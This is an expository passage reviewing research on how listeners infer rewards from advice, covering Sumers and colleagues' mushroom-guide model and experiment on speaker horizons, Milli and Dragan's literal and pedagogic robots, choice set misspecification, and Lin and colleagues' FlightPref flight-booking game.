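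If the pragmatic listener always takes the mushroom with the highest expected reward, she averages 0.85 per later patch after this instruction, compared with 0.25 for the literal listener. She still misses some of the best mushrooms. For example, where spotted red and spotted green mushrooms grow together, she takes the red one and loses 2 points.

The listener who assumes a very long horizon averages only 0.46. She reasons that if green had been good, the guide would have sent her to look for a green mushroom. Her reasoning assumes he was thinking of the whole forest, but he was thinking of only three mushrooms, none of them green.

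In Sumers and colleagues' simulations over all 84 starting patches, a listener who knew the speaker's horizon had the largest advantage over a literal listener when that horizon was short. A speaker with a long horizon already tries to be useful at later patches, so a listener loses less by interpreting the words literally.

### What silence about green means

To interpret a description, the tourist also has to consider what the guide would otherwise have said. Suppose the tourist knows that green is worth either +2 or 0, and thinks the two equally likely. No green mushroom is in sight, and the guide says "Spotted is +1." How likely the guide was to say this depends on his horizon and on what green is worth. The probabilities in the first two columns below are invented.

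| Horizon | Chance he says this if green is +2 | Chance he says this if green is 0 | Her probability that green is +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 or 10, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

With a horizon of 1, he has no reason to mention green whatever it is worth, so she learns nothing from his silence. With a horizon of 10, he would probably have mentioned green if it were worth +2, so his silence is strong evidence that it isn't. Her probability that green is worth +2 falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1.

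These probabilities can change what she does. Suppose she finds a patch with a solid green mushroom and another mushroom that she knows is worth 0.5, and she knows that solid caps are worth 0. If she assumed a horizon of 1, she expects the green mushroom to be worth 1 and takes it. If she assumed a horizon of 10, she expects it to be worth 0.2 and leaves it. If she considered both horizons, she expects about 0.71 and takes it.

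The complete-reward reading, by contrast, sets green to 0 whatever the guide's horizon. Even a very long horizon doesn't justify that. In posteriors that Sumers and colleagues calculated, a listener who hears "green is +2" concludes that no texture is likely to be worth as much as +2 or as little as −2. Spots could still have a moderate weight, because the guide would have mentioned green first.

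The listener in their model doesn't assume that the number in a description is correct either. After hearing "spotted is +1", she still thinks +2 is quite possible. The modeled speaker doesn't care whether a sentence is true, so he might say +1 when the weight is +2 if both sentences lead to good choices. She could trust the number more if the speaker also valued truth.

### Inferring the horizon

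The tourist usually has to guess how far ahead the guide was thinking. The latent-horizon listener considers every horizon, weights each by its prior probability P(H), and adds up the results:

L₁(w | u, A) ∝ Σ_H S₁(u | w, A, H) · P(H) · P(w)

In the example about green, she also learns about the horizon, because a guide with a horizon of 1 says "spotted is +1" with probability 0.9, while one with a horizon of 10 says it with an average probability of 0.5. Hearing it raises her probability that the horizon is 1 from 0.5 to 0.64. Her final answer is the average of her answers for the two horizons, weighted by their probabilities: 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.1 ≈ 0.36.

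Whether the guide gives an instruction or a description is also evidence about his horizon. Suppose an onlooker knows the weights and wants to guess the horizon. The guide is at the patch with the spotted red, solid red and striped blue mushrooms, and can say one of four sentences: "Take the spotted red one", "Spotted is +1", "Blue is −2" or "Green is +2". With β = 10, the earlier calculations of what each sentence earns at this patch and later ones give the probability of each sentence at each horizon. The onlooker initially considers horizons of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 equally likely, at 0.17 each. If the guide gives the instruction, the probability of a horizon of 1 rises to 0.80. If he says "Spotted is +1", it rises only to 0.29, and a horizon of 2 becomes the most likely, at 0.37.

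The tourist doesn't know the weights, so she has to infer them and the horizon together. Sumers and colleagues give her the same six horizons with equal prior probabilities and find a similar pattern at this patch. Both sentences lead her to the spotted red mushroom, but the instruction suggests a short horizon, while the description suggests that the guide was thinking beyond this patch and that spots in particular are good.

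Sumers and colleagues also simulated a listener who could be wrong about the speaker's horizon. The speaker always had a horizon of 1, while the listener assumed horizons from 1 to 10. When she overestimated the horizon, she generalized too much and earned less at later patches than a literal listener who made no inferences. A listener who inferred the horizon and the reward together drew more cautious conclusions and largely avoided this problem, though she did not do as well as one who knew the horizon.

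The overestimating listener did worse in the simulation than in the instruction-only example, where she averaged 0.46 and still beat the literal listener. One likely reason is that speakers in the simulation could also give descriptions, so a speaker with a horizon of 10 would almost never give an instruction. A listener who is sure of that horizon and hears an instruction anyway has to look for reward functions that would make the instruction sensible, and these may be very different from the true one. The latent-horizon listener can instead conclude that the horizon was short.

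### Wrongly assuming that someone is teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examine a closely related mistake. A robot knows that walking on the pavement is always allowed, and has to infer whether walking on the grass is too by watching someone walk to a goal. If it is allowed, someone who only wants to reach the goal uses grass or pavement equally often, while someone who is trying to teach the robot always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

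Now the person walks on the pavement. If a robot began with even odds and assumes that she isn't teaching, its probability that grass is allowed falls to 1/3. For a second robot that began with the same odds but assumes that she is teaching, the probability falls to 0, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If she was just walking to the goal, the second robot has ruled out something that is true a third of the time.

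Milli and Dragan call people who simply pursue their goal "literal" and people who teach "pedagogic", and they use the same names for robots that expect each kind of person. Their literal robot differs from the literal listener of the mushroom model because it infers the reward from what the person does. In that respect it is more like a pragmatic listener who assumes a horizon of 1.

They prove that, whenever person and robot share the same payoff, the four pairings rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

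1. Pedagogic person, pedagogic robot
2. Pedagogic person, literal robot
3. Literal person, literal robot
4. Literal person, pedagogic robot

The proof has three steps. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so pairing 1 is at least as good as pairing 2. A pedagogic person adapts her behaviour to a literal robot and does at least as well with it as a literal person would, so pairing 2 is at least as good as pairing 3. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so pairing 3 is at least as good as pairing 4. It follows that a robot that fails to notice a person is teaching (pairing 2) does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes she is (pairing 4).

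The grass example shows how a tie can arise. If the robots only have to guess whether grass is allowed, both guess no after seeing the person on the pavement, and they are right equally often. Their different probability estimates matter when the best action depends on how likely it is that grass is allowed. Suppose a robot that later crosses the grass would gain 3 points if it is allowed and lose 1 if it isn't. The literal robot puts the probability that grass is allowed at 1/3, so it expects to gain 0.33 points on average and crosses, while the pedagogic robot never does.

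Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who had walked through grids of coloured tiles in an earlier experiment. Each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points, and reaching the goal earned 10. Some people earned points only for their own walk. Others knew that a learner would watch them and received a bonus for the learner's score. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot identified the rewards less accurately when people weren't teaching than the literal robot did when they were. More surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant.

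People who try to teach evidently don't always do it as the model predicts, since the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of those asked to teach. In simulations where only 70 per cent of people followed it, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That explains only part of the result, because even at 90 per cent the pedagogic robot should still have been more accurate than the literal one. Real people must have differed from the model in other ways too.

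The pedagogic robot was no more accurate with a model that mixed both kinds of behaviour, although that model fitted people much better. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still give worse inferences. In their counterexample, people with one reward do *x* twice and *y* once, and people with another do *y* twice and *z* four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly. Another swaps the frequencies of *y* and *z* for the second reward, which makes the data a quarter as likely. Only *y* occurs under both rewards. When it does, the first model gives each reward a probability of 1/2, while the second gives the second reward the correct probability of 2/3, since two of the three cases of *y* came from people with that reward.

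However, the inaccurate model is better at inferring the reward only by luck. Both models start from even odds, although the second reward produced six of the nine observations. If they started from the true odds, the accurate model would be better at inference too. So the counterexample partly shows that a listener with a good model of how guides talk can still infer the wrong reward if her prior beliefs about what guides like are inaccurate.

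Sumers and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to be wary of assuming a long horizon. The first and last steps of the proof also hold here, because a listener who is right about the horizon does at least as well on average as one who is wrong. The middle step holds only if a guide with a long horizon is at least as useful at later patches as one with a short horizon, even to a tourist who assumes the short one. That seems likely, since "green is +2" helps almost any listener, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Assuming a short horizon also isn't always better for a mixed group of speakers, since assuming a horizon of 4 did better than assuming 1 with people's real utterances.

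### Misjudging the options

The listener can also be wrong about which options the speaker was choosing from, even with the right horizon. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts. A cheaper packet with more peanuts was on the shelf, but the shopper didn't notice it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

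In the forest, a mistake of this kind can teach the tourist the opposite of the truth. Suppose the guide's patch holds a striped red mushroom (−1), a solid blue one (−2) and a striped blue one (−3). He says "Take the striped red one," the least bad of the three. The tourist hears about this later and thinks he was choosing among three red mushrooms, one striped, one solid and one spotted. She concludes that striped is the best texture, when it is the worst.

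The paper tested such mistakes with simulated people and robots in four grids with lava. It measured regret, the true reward that the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. Most mistakes did no harm, and the median regret was 0 for each of the five kinds. Regret averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7 in one case for the kind in the forest example, where the person's real options and the robot's version of them each included some that the other lacked, and the best option was only in the robot's version. For the other four kinds, regret averaged between −0.04 and 0.23.

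Negative regret means that the mistake helped, which can happen when a wrong assumption makes the robot more confident of something true. The paper proves that regret averages 0 if the person would choose the same thing from either set and each mistake is as likely as its reverse, because swapping the real and assumed sets turns every loss into an equal gain. But real mistakes may all go the same way. In one test, the simulated person took "goal" to mean the end of the route and considered only routes that finished there. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This assumption led to a regret of 0.67.

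The paper tentatively advises robots to assume too many options rather than too few. For the tourist, this conflicts with the advice to assume a short horizon. If she treats "Take the spotted red one" as a choice from all nine mushrooms, she averages 0.46 at later patches, compared with 0.85 if she considers only the three that were there. A larger set is safest when the extra options are no better than the one the person chose, but here they include the spotted green mushroom, which is better than the spotted red one.

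The listener's inference also depends on which sentences the guide could have said. In the example about green, her probability that green is good dropped to 0.1 on the assumption that he could have said "green is +2". If he is speaking a foreign language and doesn't know the word for green, he is as likely to talk about spots when green is good as when it isn't, so her probability should stay at 0.5 however long his horizon. Similarly, someone who fills in a form with boxes only for price and departure time reveals nothing about legroom by not mentioning it.

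### Computing cost and the choice of prior

In the mushroom world, the calculation is small. A literal tourist's picks after a given sentence don't depend on the true weights, so a program can compute the average features of her picks once for each of the 39 sentences, both for the present patch and for later ones. Multiplying these averages by the weights gives the present and future utilities. With 15,625 reward functions, that takes about 1.2 million short multiplications per patch. Considering six horizons instead of one only requires combining the same utilities six times.

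The number of reward functions grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features with five possible weights each would give about 95 trillion. Real speakers also have far more than 39 sentences to choose from, and the listener has to compare the sentence they chose with the alternatives.

When actions affect later ones, assessing even one alternative reward takes a lot of computation. To calculate Z(w) exactly in Lavaland, Rob would have to plan a route for every reward that Alice could have written, and there are infinitely many. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two shortcuts. One is to plan for only a random sample of rewards. The other is to plan once, with the reward that Alice did write, and treat the resulting behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times. Rob can then use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to infer the true reward from these demonstrations. The more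 Rob trusts Alice's skill, the larger β is.

Choosing a prior would still be a problem with faster computers. In the example about green, the tourist's probability that green is worth +2 was 0.36 when she thought horizons of 1 and 10 equally likely. It would be 0.17 if she had given the longer horizon a prior probability of 0.9, and 0.48 if she had given it 0.1. One sentence from the guide can't correct much of a mistake in the prior, although several could. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly object that priors over rewards are hard for people to supply, which is one reason their method requires only a single written reward.

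Sumers and colleagues treat the six horizons as equally likely, which isn't neutral because it gives a probability of 5/6 to horizons of 5 or less. The formula also assumes that the horizon is unrelated to the weights, which may be wrong for real speakers. For example, a person with a severe nut allergy is probably more likely than others to speak with all her future meals in mind.

The tourist often knows more about the likely horizon than a fixed list of horizons can capture. If the guide is walking with her to the next patch, she should give most of the probability to a horizon of 1. If he is waving goodbye at the edge of the forest, a long horizon is much more plausible, and she has more reason to wonder why he didn't mention green.

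## An experiment with mushroom guides

Simulated guides are programmed to follow the speaker formula. Sumers and colleagues tested whether people talk the same way by having participants play the guide and measuring how much of the reward each kind of listener could recover from what the participants said.

### The guides' task

The researchers recruited 119 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants learned the weights of the six features and took a quiz on them. Those who failed received $2 and did not continue. The rest advised a series of tourists and received $4, regardless of the quality of their advice.

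Participants saw an itinerary for each tourist, which began with a patch of three visible mushrooms and continued with zero, one or three patches whose contents were hidden, for a horizon of 1, 2 or 4 patches. They could accompany the tourist only to the first patch and had to choose the most helpful thing to say there. The "Instruct Them" button opened menus for naming one of the nine mushrooms, and the "Teach Them" button opened menus for pairing a feature with a value.

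Searching 30 descriptions would have taken longer than searching nine instructions, so Sumers and colleagues removed the two features whose value was 0, red and solid, and the option of describing a feature as 0. That left 16 descriptions, of which four were true: "green is +2", "blue is −2", "spotted is +1" and "striped is −1". They also shuffled which features had which values between participants, in case people notice colours more readily than textures, and translated the answers back afterwards.

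Participants never learned how their advice turned out. The tourists did not exist, and the listeners were programs that processed the sentences later.

Eight additional trials checked attention. In these, the participant had to describe spots or stripes and chose only the number. Sumers and colleagues excluded anyone who gave the true number in fewer than seven of these trials. After this and the other checks, 99 people remained. Each had advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 utterances, spread about evenly over the three horizons.

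### What the guides said

People favoured instructions at a horizon of 1 and descriptions at horizons of 2 and 4, as the model predicts. The change in what they said was very clear between horizons of 1 and 2 (χ² = 336.1, p < 0.001) and much weaker between 2 and 4 (χ² = 40.3, p = 0.04). Both tests treat every utterance as independent, although each person supplied 28, so the second result is shaky. The model doesn't predict a large change between 2 and 4, since its speakers have mostly switched to descriptions by a horizon of 2.

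Participants gave 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions. According to the main text, 96 of the 99 people used both. The appendix lists 93 who used both, three who only instructed and three who only described. These figures add up to 99, so 93 is probably correct. Habits varied a good deal, but nearly everyone described more as the horizon grew.

People almost always named a mushroom with a positive reward, and 43 per cent of instructions named the spotted green one, the best in the forest, although it grows in only a third of the patches. Either people were more likely to give an instruction when that mushroom was present, or they sometimes named it when it was absent. Both would make sense for a guide thinking about later patches, because this instruction generalizes better than any other.

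People's descriptions were almost always true. The model had predicted exaggerations such as "spotted is +2", which make a literal listener more likely to take the right mushroom. But people regularly chose a true sentence instead, even though it would have earned the tourist slightly less.

The set-up may have encouraged this honesty. The opening quiz asked for the same numbers that a true description contains, and guides had to answer the attention checks truthfully to be included in the data. The checks can't have screened out exaggerators directly, because the features were worth +1 and −1 and guides could only choose values from −1 to +1. Guides here also had less need to exaggerate, because a guide who wanted to be sure that the tourist took the spotted red mushroom could tell her to take it.

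### What the listeners recovered

Sumers and colleagues gave each of the 2,772 utterances to five listeners and calculated the future reward. Picking at random would earn 0 per patch and knowing all the weights would earn 1.75. They then let the listeners keep learning by taste for 25 patches and recorded their regret, the reward they missed by not always taking the best mushroom.

| Listener | Future reward | Regret after 25 choices |
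|---|---|---|
| No advice, only tasting | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Every pragmatic listener earned more than the literal one. The best, the latent-horizon listener, earned just over half the maximum from a single sentence.

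The latent-horizon listener also did slightly better than the listener who knew the true horizon, even though she had less information. The difference was 0.011 points per patch (95 per cent confidence interval 0.006 to 0.017). Sumers and colleagues attribute it to people not following the theory exactly. A guide may not consider every patch the tourist will visit when he chooses his words. If he gives an instruction to a tourist with four patches to visit, perhaps because he always gives instructions, the listener who knows the true horizon has to assume he meant it for all four, while the latent-horizon listener can conclude that he was thinking only of the first.

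This advantage depends on β, which sets how reliably the pragmatic listeners expect the guide to choose the best utterance. Sumers and colleagues tried whole numbers from 1 to 10 on the participants' own utterances and kept 3, which worked well for both listeners. At β = 1, the listener who knew the horizon scored 0.87, against 0.85 for the one who inferred it. At β = 4 and above, it scored about 0.02 lower than the other. Inferring the horizon thus made the listener less sensitive to a poor choice of β, which may matter more in practice than a difference of 0.01.

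A listener that assumed a horizon of 4 scored 0.91, less than 0.03 below one that inferred the horizon. Most of the gain over the literal listener therefore came from reasoning about the guide with a reasonable guess at his horizon. Inferring the horizon might add more among speakers whose horizons range from one choice to hundreds, but nobody in this experiment had a horizon above 4.

### Why the long assumption did better

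In the mushroom game, the listener who assumed a horizon of 4 clearly beat the one who assumed a horizon of 1. This contrasts with Milli and Dragan's suggestion that it may be safer for a robot to assume that people are not teaching, since the closest counterpart to that assumption in the game is a horizon of 1.

Part of the explanation is the mix of itineraries. Each assumption was right for a third of the tourists. For the remaining third, the horizon was 2, and a guide with that horizon gives the present patch half of the weight. A listener who assumes a horizon of 4 thinks the guide gives it a quarter, while one who assumes 1 thinks the guide gives it all, so assuming 4 is closer to the truth for this group.

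The short assumption also has a drawback specific to this model. Suppose a guide says "green is +2" at one of the 20 patches where nothing green grows. A tourist who assumes a horizon of 1 believes the guide cares only about this patch, where the value of green makes no difference. The modelled guide doesn't care about truth either, so he would have been just as likely to say this if green were worth −2. The tourist therefore learns nothing about green and still expects it to be worth 0. A literal listener would have believed the guide and earned 1.28 in each later patch.

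The experiment shows that assuming a short horizon is not the safe choice when speakers describe things honestly and with later choices in mind. The listener who assumes a horizon of 1 sometimes discards a true statement, which helps explain why she beat the literal listener by only about 0.03. Milli and Dragan's cautious robot draws weaker conclusions from what it sees but doesn't discard true statements, so the experiment doesn't refute their theorem. The theorem also doesn't rank fixed assumptions for a mixed group of speakers.

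Milli and Dragan also found that estimating how much each person was teaching brought no improvement, whereas inferring the horizon helped in the mushroom experiment. One likely reason is that the choice between an instruction and a description is a much stronger clue to the horizon than a path across coloured tiles is to whether the walker is trying to teach.

### Gains on instructions, losses on descriptions

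The latent-horizon listener's advantage over the literal one came entirely from instructions. She gained an average of 0.42 per later patch on instructions but lost 0.07 on descriptions.

An instruction leaves the most to infer. A literal listener can use it only where the named mushroom grows, so it can earn her at most 0.75 per patch. Because 57 per cent of the instructions named something other than the best mushroom, they averaged at most 0.61. The descriptions must then have averaged at least about 0.92 to bring the overall figure to 0.79. (The four true descriptions would average 0.81 if people used them equally often, so people evidently favoured the two colours, which are more useful.) Adding the gain and the loss brings both kinds of utterance to roughly 0.9 to 1, so a listener who reasons about the guide can learn about as much from an instruction as from a description.

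The listener loses reward on descriptions because she expects a guide who would misstate the numbers to influence her choice, so she doesn't fully believe "spotted is +1". She also draws conclusions about features he left out, because she assumes he chose his sentences by a rule he wasn't following. If she had taken descriptions literally and reasoned only about instructions, she would have earned between 0.97 and 0.98, more than any listener in the table. That strategy was chosen in hindsight, but it is consistent with the remedy that Sumers and colleagues propose, which is to model a speaker who also values truth. They developed such a model in later work on truthfulness and relevance.

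A listener with such a model could do even better. If she knows that the guide tells the truth, she can also learn from which of the four true descriptions he chose. At a short horizon, for example, "striped is −1" suggests that avoiding stripes was the most useful thing to know at that patch.

### Advice combined with tasting

A real tourist would also learn from the mushrooms she eats. To add this, Sumers and colleagues used Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing trying things out against using what one already knows. At each patch the learner does the following:

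1. Draw one list of weights at random, giving more probable lists a greater chance.
2. Take the mushroom that would be best if this list were correct.
3. Taste it and update the probabilities.

When the learner knows little about a feature, the lists she draws will sometimes give it a high value, so she tries mushrooms that have it. As evidence accumulates, her draws become more alike and she stops experimenting. With each taste in the simulation, she observed the true reward plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1.

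To combine tasting with advice, the learner draws at least 100 lists that fit her experience, weights each by how probable it is given the guide's sentence, and picks one. Sumers and colleagues ran this procedure five times for each utterance, which made 13,860 runs per listener.

Without advice, the learner lost 12.14 points over 25 patches. Picking at random would have lost her about 44, so she learned fast on her own. One sentence from a guide cut the loss to 10.23 if she took it literally and to between 9.42 and 9.76 if she reasoned about it. The largest reduction was therefore about 22 per cent. That percentage doesn't generalize, as Sumers and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose an easy learning problem. With noisier tastes, the advice would have helped more.

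Tasting also shrinks the differences between listeners. A gap of 0.15 per patch between the literal and latent-horizon listeners would add up to nearly 4 points over 25 patches if neither learned anything more. The actual gap was 0.68, because listeners soon learn by tasting what they failed to infer. Careful interpretation therefore matters most when mistakes do serious harm or feedback is rare, as with poisonous mushrooms.

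The top two listeners switched places on this measure, and the one who knew the horizon had 0.12 less regret than the latent-horizon listener, who inferred it (p = 0.03). Sumers and colleagues suggest that this is because she is less certain of her conclusions. Uncertainty does little harm when she acts on her average estimate, but Thompson sampling acts on a single draw from her beliefs, and uncertain beliefs produce more draws that are far from the true value. Her disadvantage is small, at 0.005 points per patch, and she does not need to know the horizon.

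The literal listener takes the mushroom named in her instruction whenever it is there, even after tasting has taught her that another is better. If a guide told her to take the solid green one, worth 2, she will pass over the spotted green one, worth 3, in each of the 7 patches out of 84 where both grow, and lose about 2 points over 25 patches. If he had named the spotted red one, worth 1, she would lose about 6 points, even if she knew every weight perfectly. In the simulation, literal listeners learned quickly at first because the instruction sent them to a good mushroom, but they kept losing points afterward. The pragmatic listener instead treats the instruction as evidence about the weights, which later evidence can override.

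### How much the set-up decided

Participants learned in training how tourists would respond to each kind of sentence, including that a tourist would choose at random if the named mushroom was missing. Under that rule, an instruction is plainly a poor choice for a tourist with three more patches to visit, and participants could work this out even if they wouldn't normally avoid instructions in such cases. Outside the experiment, a guide who says "take the spotted red one" may count on the tourist to notice that spots are good. The results therefore show that people can choose words to suit a stated horizon and a literal-minded listener, but not how often they do so unprompted.

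For the same reason, the pragmatic listeners had an advantage that wouldn't last in a longer relationship. They drew inferences from people who thought they were talking to a literal listener. People who discover that their listener draws inferences may start leaving more unsaid.

The experimenters also told participants the rewards, and a pop-up listed them throughout. A person who books a flight has to work out how much each feature matters to her, perhaps while looking at the options, and may mention price because the prices are on the screen. Supplying information also matters for the honesty result, because *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* points out that honesty in this game amounts to agreeing with what the experimenters supplied.

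The menus let speakers name one mushroom, or one feature with one number. They could not say "I prefer green, but any spotted one will do", compare two features, or give a reason. The screen showed the horizon, and choices did not affect later patches. The experiment therefore gives good evidence for the speaker model in this restricted setting, but rather little about conversation, where a listener must first work out which features a sentence is about.

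### Advice that people read

No published study seems to have replicated the horizon result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) nevertheless cites it as a reason for designers to collect instructions when the time horizon is short and descriptions when it is long. Other researchers reused the game in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) to compare telling with showing. Their teachers and students were simulated, so again no person had to interpret the message.

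In a related project, *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) had people teach each other concepts in real time, either in words or by demonstration. The first experiment had 416 participants. The researchers varied how complex the concepts were and found that language had the advantage for complex ones. This supports the premise that words carry general information well, but not the claim about horizons.

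*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later study of people who combine advice with their own experience. In the study, 120 people played simple video games whose rules they had to discover. A third played without help, a third read advice from an earlier human player, and a third read advice from a computer model that had played the game. Advisers wrote free text for "future players who have not yet played the game", so every adviser had a long horizon.

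The median number of attempts players needed fell from 4 to 2.25 when they had advice from another person. Warnings cut deaths by 37 to 67 per cent in four of the games, for both people and models. The advice helped least in games that mainly tested reflexes.

The model's rule for learning resembles the mushroom tourist's. It multiplies two kinds of evidence for each possible set of game rules *T*, from experience *E* and from language *L*:

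P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) · P(L | T) · P(T)

Colas and colleagues used a language model to calculate P(*L* | *T*), the probability that someone who believed those rules would write that exact message. This replaces the fixed set of utterances and lets the learner interpret ordinary sentences. The calculation leaves out the horizon, which would matter if the same player sometimes gave advice for the next move and sometimes for the whole game.

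About 11 per cent of the human messages contained errors, and some did lasting harm. In one game, a player wrongly warned a successor that green blocks were dangerous. The person and the model that read the warning never touched a green block in the first three rounds, while others touched them about five times. A learner who obeys such a warning never gets the experience that would correct it. The mushroom simulation hardly tested the effect of such errors, because its guides almost never said anything false.

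Omissions also hurt learning. In a game called *plaqueAttack*, human advisers often failed to mention important rules they had discovered, and the model learned little from their advice. When Colas and colleagues passed advice down a chain of ten simulated players, later players of this game sometimes did worse than earlier ones. The game has two strategies that work, but a message described only one, and the players who read it stopped looking for the other.

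People may also hold on to advice for longer than the simulated tourist, who uses the guide's sentence as a starting point that experience can outweigh. *The Neural Basis of Following Advice* compares this kind of model with one in which people add a bonus to every reward they get from a recommended option. If a tourist's estimate moves a little towards each new reward, her estimate for a recommended spotted red mushroom worth 1 eventually settles at 1 without the bonus. With a bonus of 1, it settles at 2, the same as for a solid green mushroom that is really twice as good. *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* reports that accurate instruction improves people's learning and inaccurate instruction often harms it. The paper suggests confirmation bias as a possible cause, with people discounting the outcomes that contradict what they were told.

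A person can protect herself from bad advice by keeping track of how good the advice has been. In the card game of *The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames*, players have to learn from each result how likely the card is to win and how likely the adviser is to be right, and then combine the two. The mushroom tourist hears only one sentence from the guide and never reconsiders how far to trust him or her. If she heard a second sentence, she could check the first against what she had tasted in between.

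## Flight requests in free language

In Lin and colleagues' flight-booking game, FlightPref, people wrote requests in their own words instead of picking sentences from menus, as the mushroom guides did. Free wording creates an ambiguity that the menus had removed. A customer who types "the JetBlue flight" may like JetBlue, or she may only be identifying the one JetBlue flight on the screen.

### The booking game

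Lin and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paired them as customer and assistant. Each customer received made-up preferences over eight features: price, number of stops, length of the longest stop, how long before a meeting the flight arrives, and whether the airline is American, Delta, JetBlue or Southwest. As with the mushrooms, a flight's reward was a weighted sum of its features. The weights were random, so some customers wanted expensive flights with long stops.

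Each game had six rounds. The weights stayed the same throughout, but each round had three new flights. In the first round, the customer described the flight she wanted. From the second round on, the assistant could book a flight straight away or ask her for a description. A correct booking added 25 points, a request for help subtracted 20, and a wrong booking subtracted 100. Every 25 points earned a bonus of 20 cents.

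Under this scoring, a guess that is right with probability *p* earns 125*p* − 100 points on average, so it beats the 20-point penalty for asking only if *p* is above 0.64. If asking always led to a correct booking worth another 25 points, *p* would have to exceed 0.84. The assistant therefore needed to know the customer's tastes quite well before guessing, and the customer had reason to say more than the first booking required. The instructions also told customers to hope that the assistant would eventually manage without their help.

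The pairs produced 2,568 messages in 813 games, or about 3.2 per game, so each message had to cover just under two rounds on average. A customer couldn't know in advance how many rounds a message would cover, because that depended on when the assistant next asked for help or made a mistake.

Some messages were useless beyond the current round, such as "i like the flight that is $64". Others went through airlines, prices and stops one by one, though even these left open how much one feature counted against another. Many fell in between. "One stop that is short" picks out a flight and also hints at a general taste. (These are the messages that Peng and colleagues later used to test their method of swapping unmentioned features.)

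### Two ways of producing a request

Lin and colleagues model the customer as someone who produces words in one of two ways. She may want the right flight now, in which case she finds the best of the three and chooses words that would lead a listener to it. Or she may describe her tastes, choosing words that suit her weights and ignoring the flights on offer. The model mixes the two:

p(u | w, A) = α · p_action(u | w, A) + (1 − α) · p_reward(u | w)

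Lin and colleagues call α the speaker's "nearsightedness". With α = 1 she only picks out flights, and with α = 0 she only describes her tastes.

Both parts come from neural networks that build on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and are trained on the players' messages. One network estimates which of the three flights a message refers to, and another estimates how well a message suits a set of weights. The listener then applies Bayes' rule to infer the weights and uses the result as its prior for the next message. Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5 throughout.

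The formula resembles the horizon utility, with α in place of 1/H, but the two speakers behave differently. The horizon speaker weighs present against future reward in a single score, so she may settle on a compromise, such as "blue is −2" for a horizon of 3 in the earlier worked example. A speaker who mixes two ways of talking would instead say "spotted is +1" a third of the time, to suit the present patch, and "green is +2" the rest of the time, to suit later ones. The tourist then averages a reward of 0.67 per choice over the three patches, compared with 0.81 from the compromise.

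The descriptive half of Lin and colleagues' speaker model doesn't maximize future reward either. It imitates how people with given reward weights tend to talk, so it would mention JetBlue just as often even if JetBlue were about to go out of business.

For the listener, α works like a prior probability that a message only picks out a flight. Let *m*₁ be the probability of the message under the first way of speaking, averaged over all the weights the listener thinks possible, and *m*₂ the same for the second. After reading the message, the probability that it only picks out a flight is:

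q = α · m₁ / (α · m₁ + (1 − α) · m₂)

The listener's beliefs about the weights then mix its conclusions under each reading, in the proportions *q* and 1 − *q*. So although α is fixed, the listener leans towards whichever reading better explains the words. In effect it is a latent-horizon listener with only two possible speakers, one who considers only this booking and one who ignores it.

### Labels and reasons

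Lin and colleagues give "i like the cheap jetblue flight" as their hard case. The customer might mention JetBlue because she likes the airline, or only because the name identifies the flight she wants for other reasons.

Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a customer likes JetBlue or doesn't care which airline she flies. One of three flights is on JetBlue, and she asks for "the JetBlue flight". The first two columns of probabilities are invented.

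| How she chose the word | Chance she says it if she likes JetBlue | Chance if she doesn't care | Probability that she likes JetBlue |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a label | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| As a reason | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Either, with α = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.095 | 0.79 |

Even when a user says "JetBlue" only to identify a flight, the word is weak evidence that they like the airline, because a JetBlue flight is more often the best of three for someone who does. But an assistant that takes the word as a reason for the choice will be nearly certain that the user likes JetBlue, and may pay extra for it on every later trip.

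The other flights can help settle the matter. If all three were JetBlue flights, the name wouldn't distinguish between them, so the customer probably mentioned it because she cares about the airline. If only one was, "JetBlue" alone would have identified it, and we would need to explain why she added "cheap". The choice between two equally good labels is also informative. In another of Lin and colleagues' examples, a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight" when it is also the expensive one. The booking alone suggests that she may like high prices. But she could have said "the expensive flight" and didn't, so the airline more likely attracted her, and she may have put up with the price.

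The mixture handles messages badly when they combine two ways of speaking. In "the cheap jetblue flight", "cheap" could be a reason and "JetBlue" a label, but the formula assigns the whole message to one way or the other. A model that made this assignment separately for each feature would suit such messages better.

### How well the listener does with new flights

Lin and colleagues tested the listener on 1,000 random sets of three flights, counting how often the best flight under its estimated weights was also the best under the true weights. They used the messages from the 91 highest-scoring games, so the results apply to pairs who communicated unusually well.

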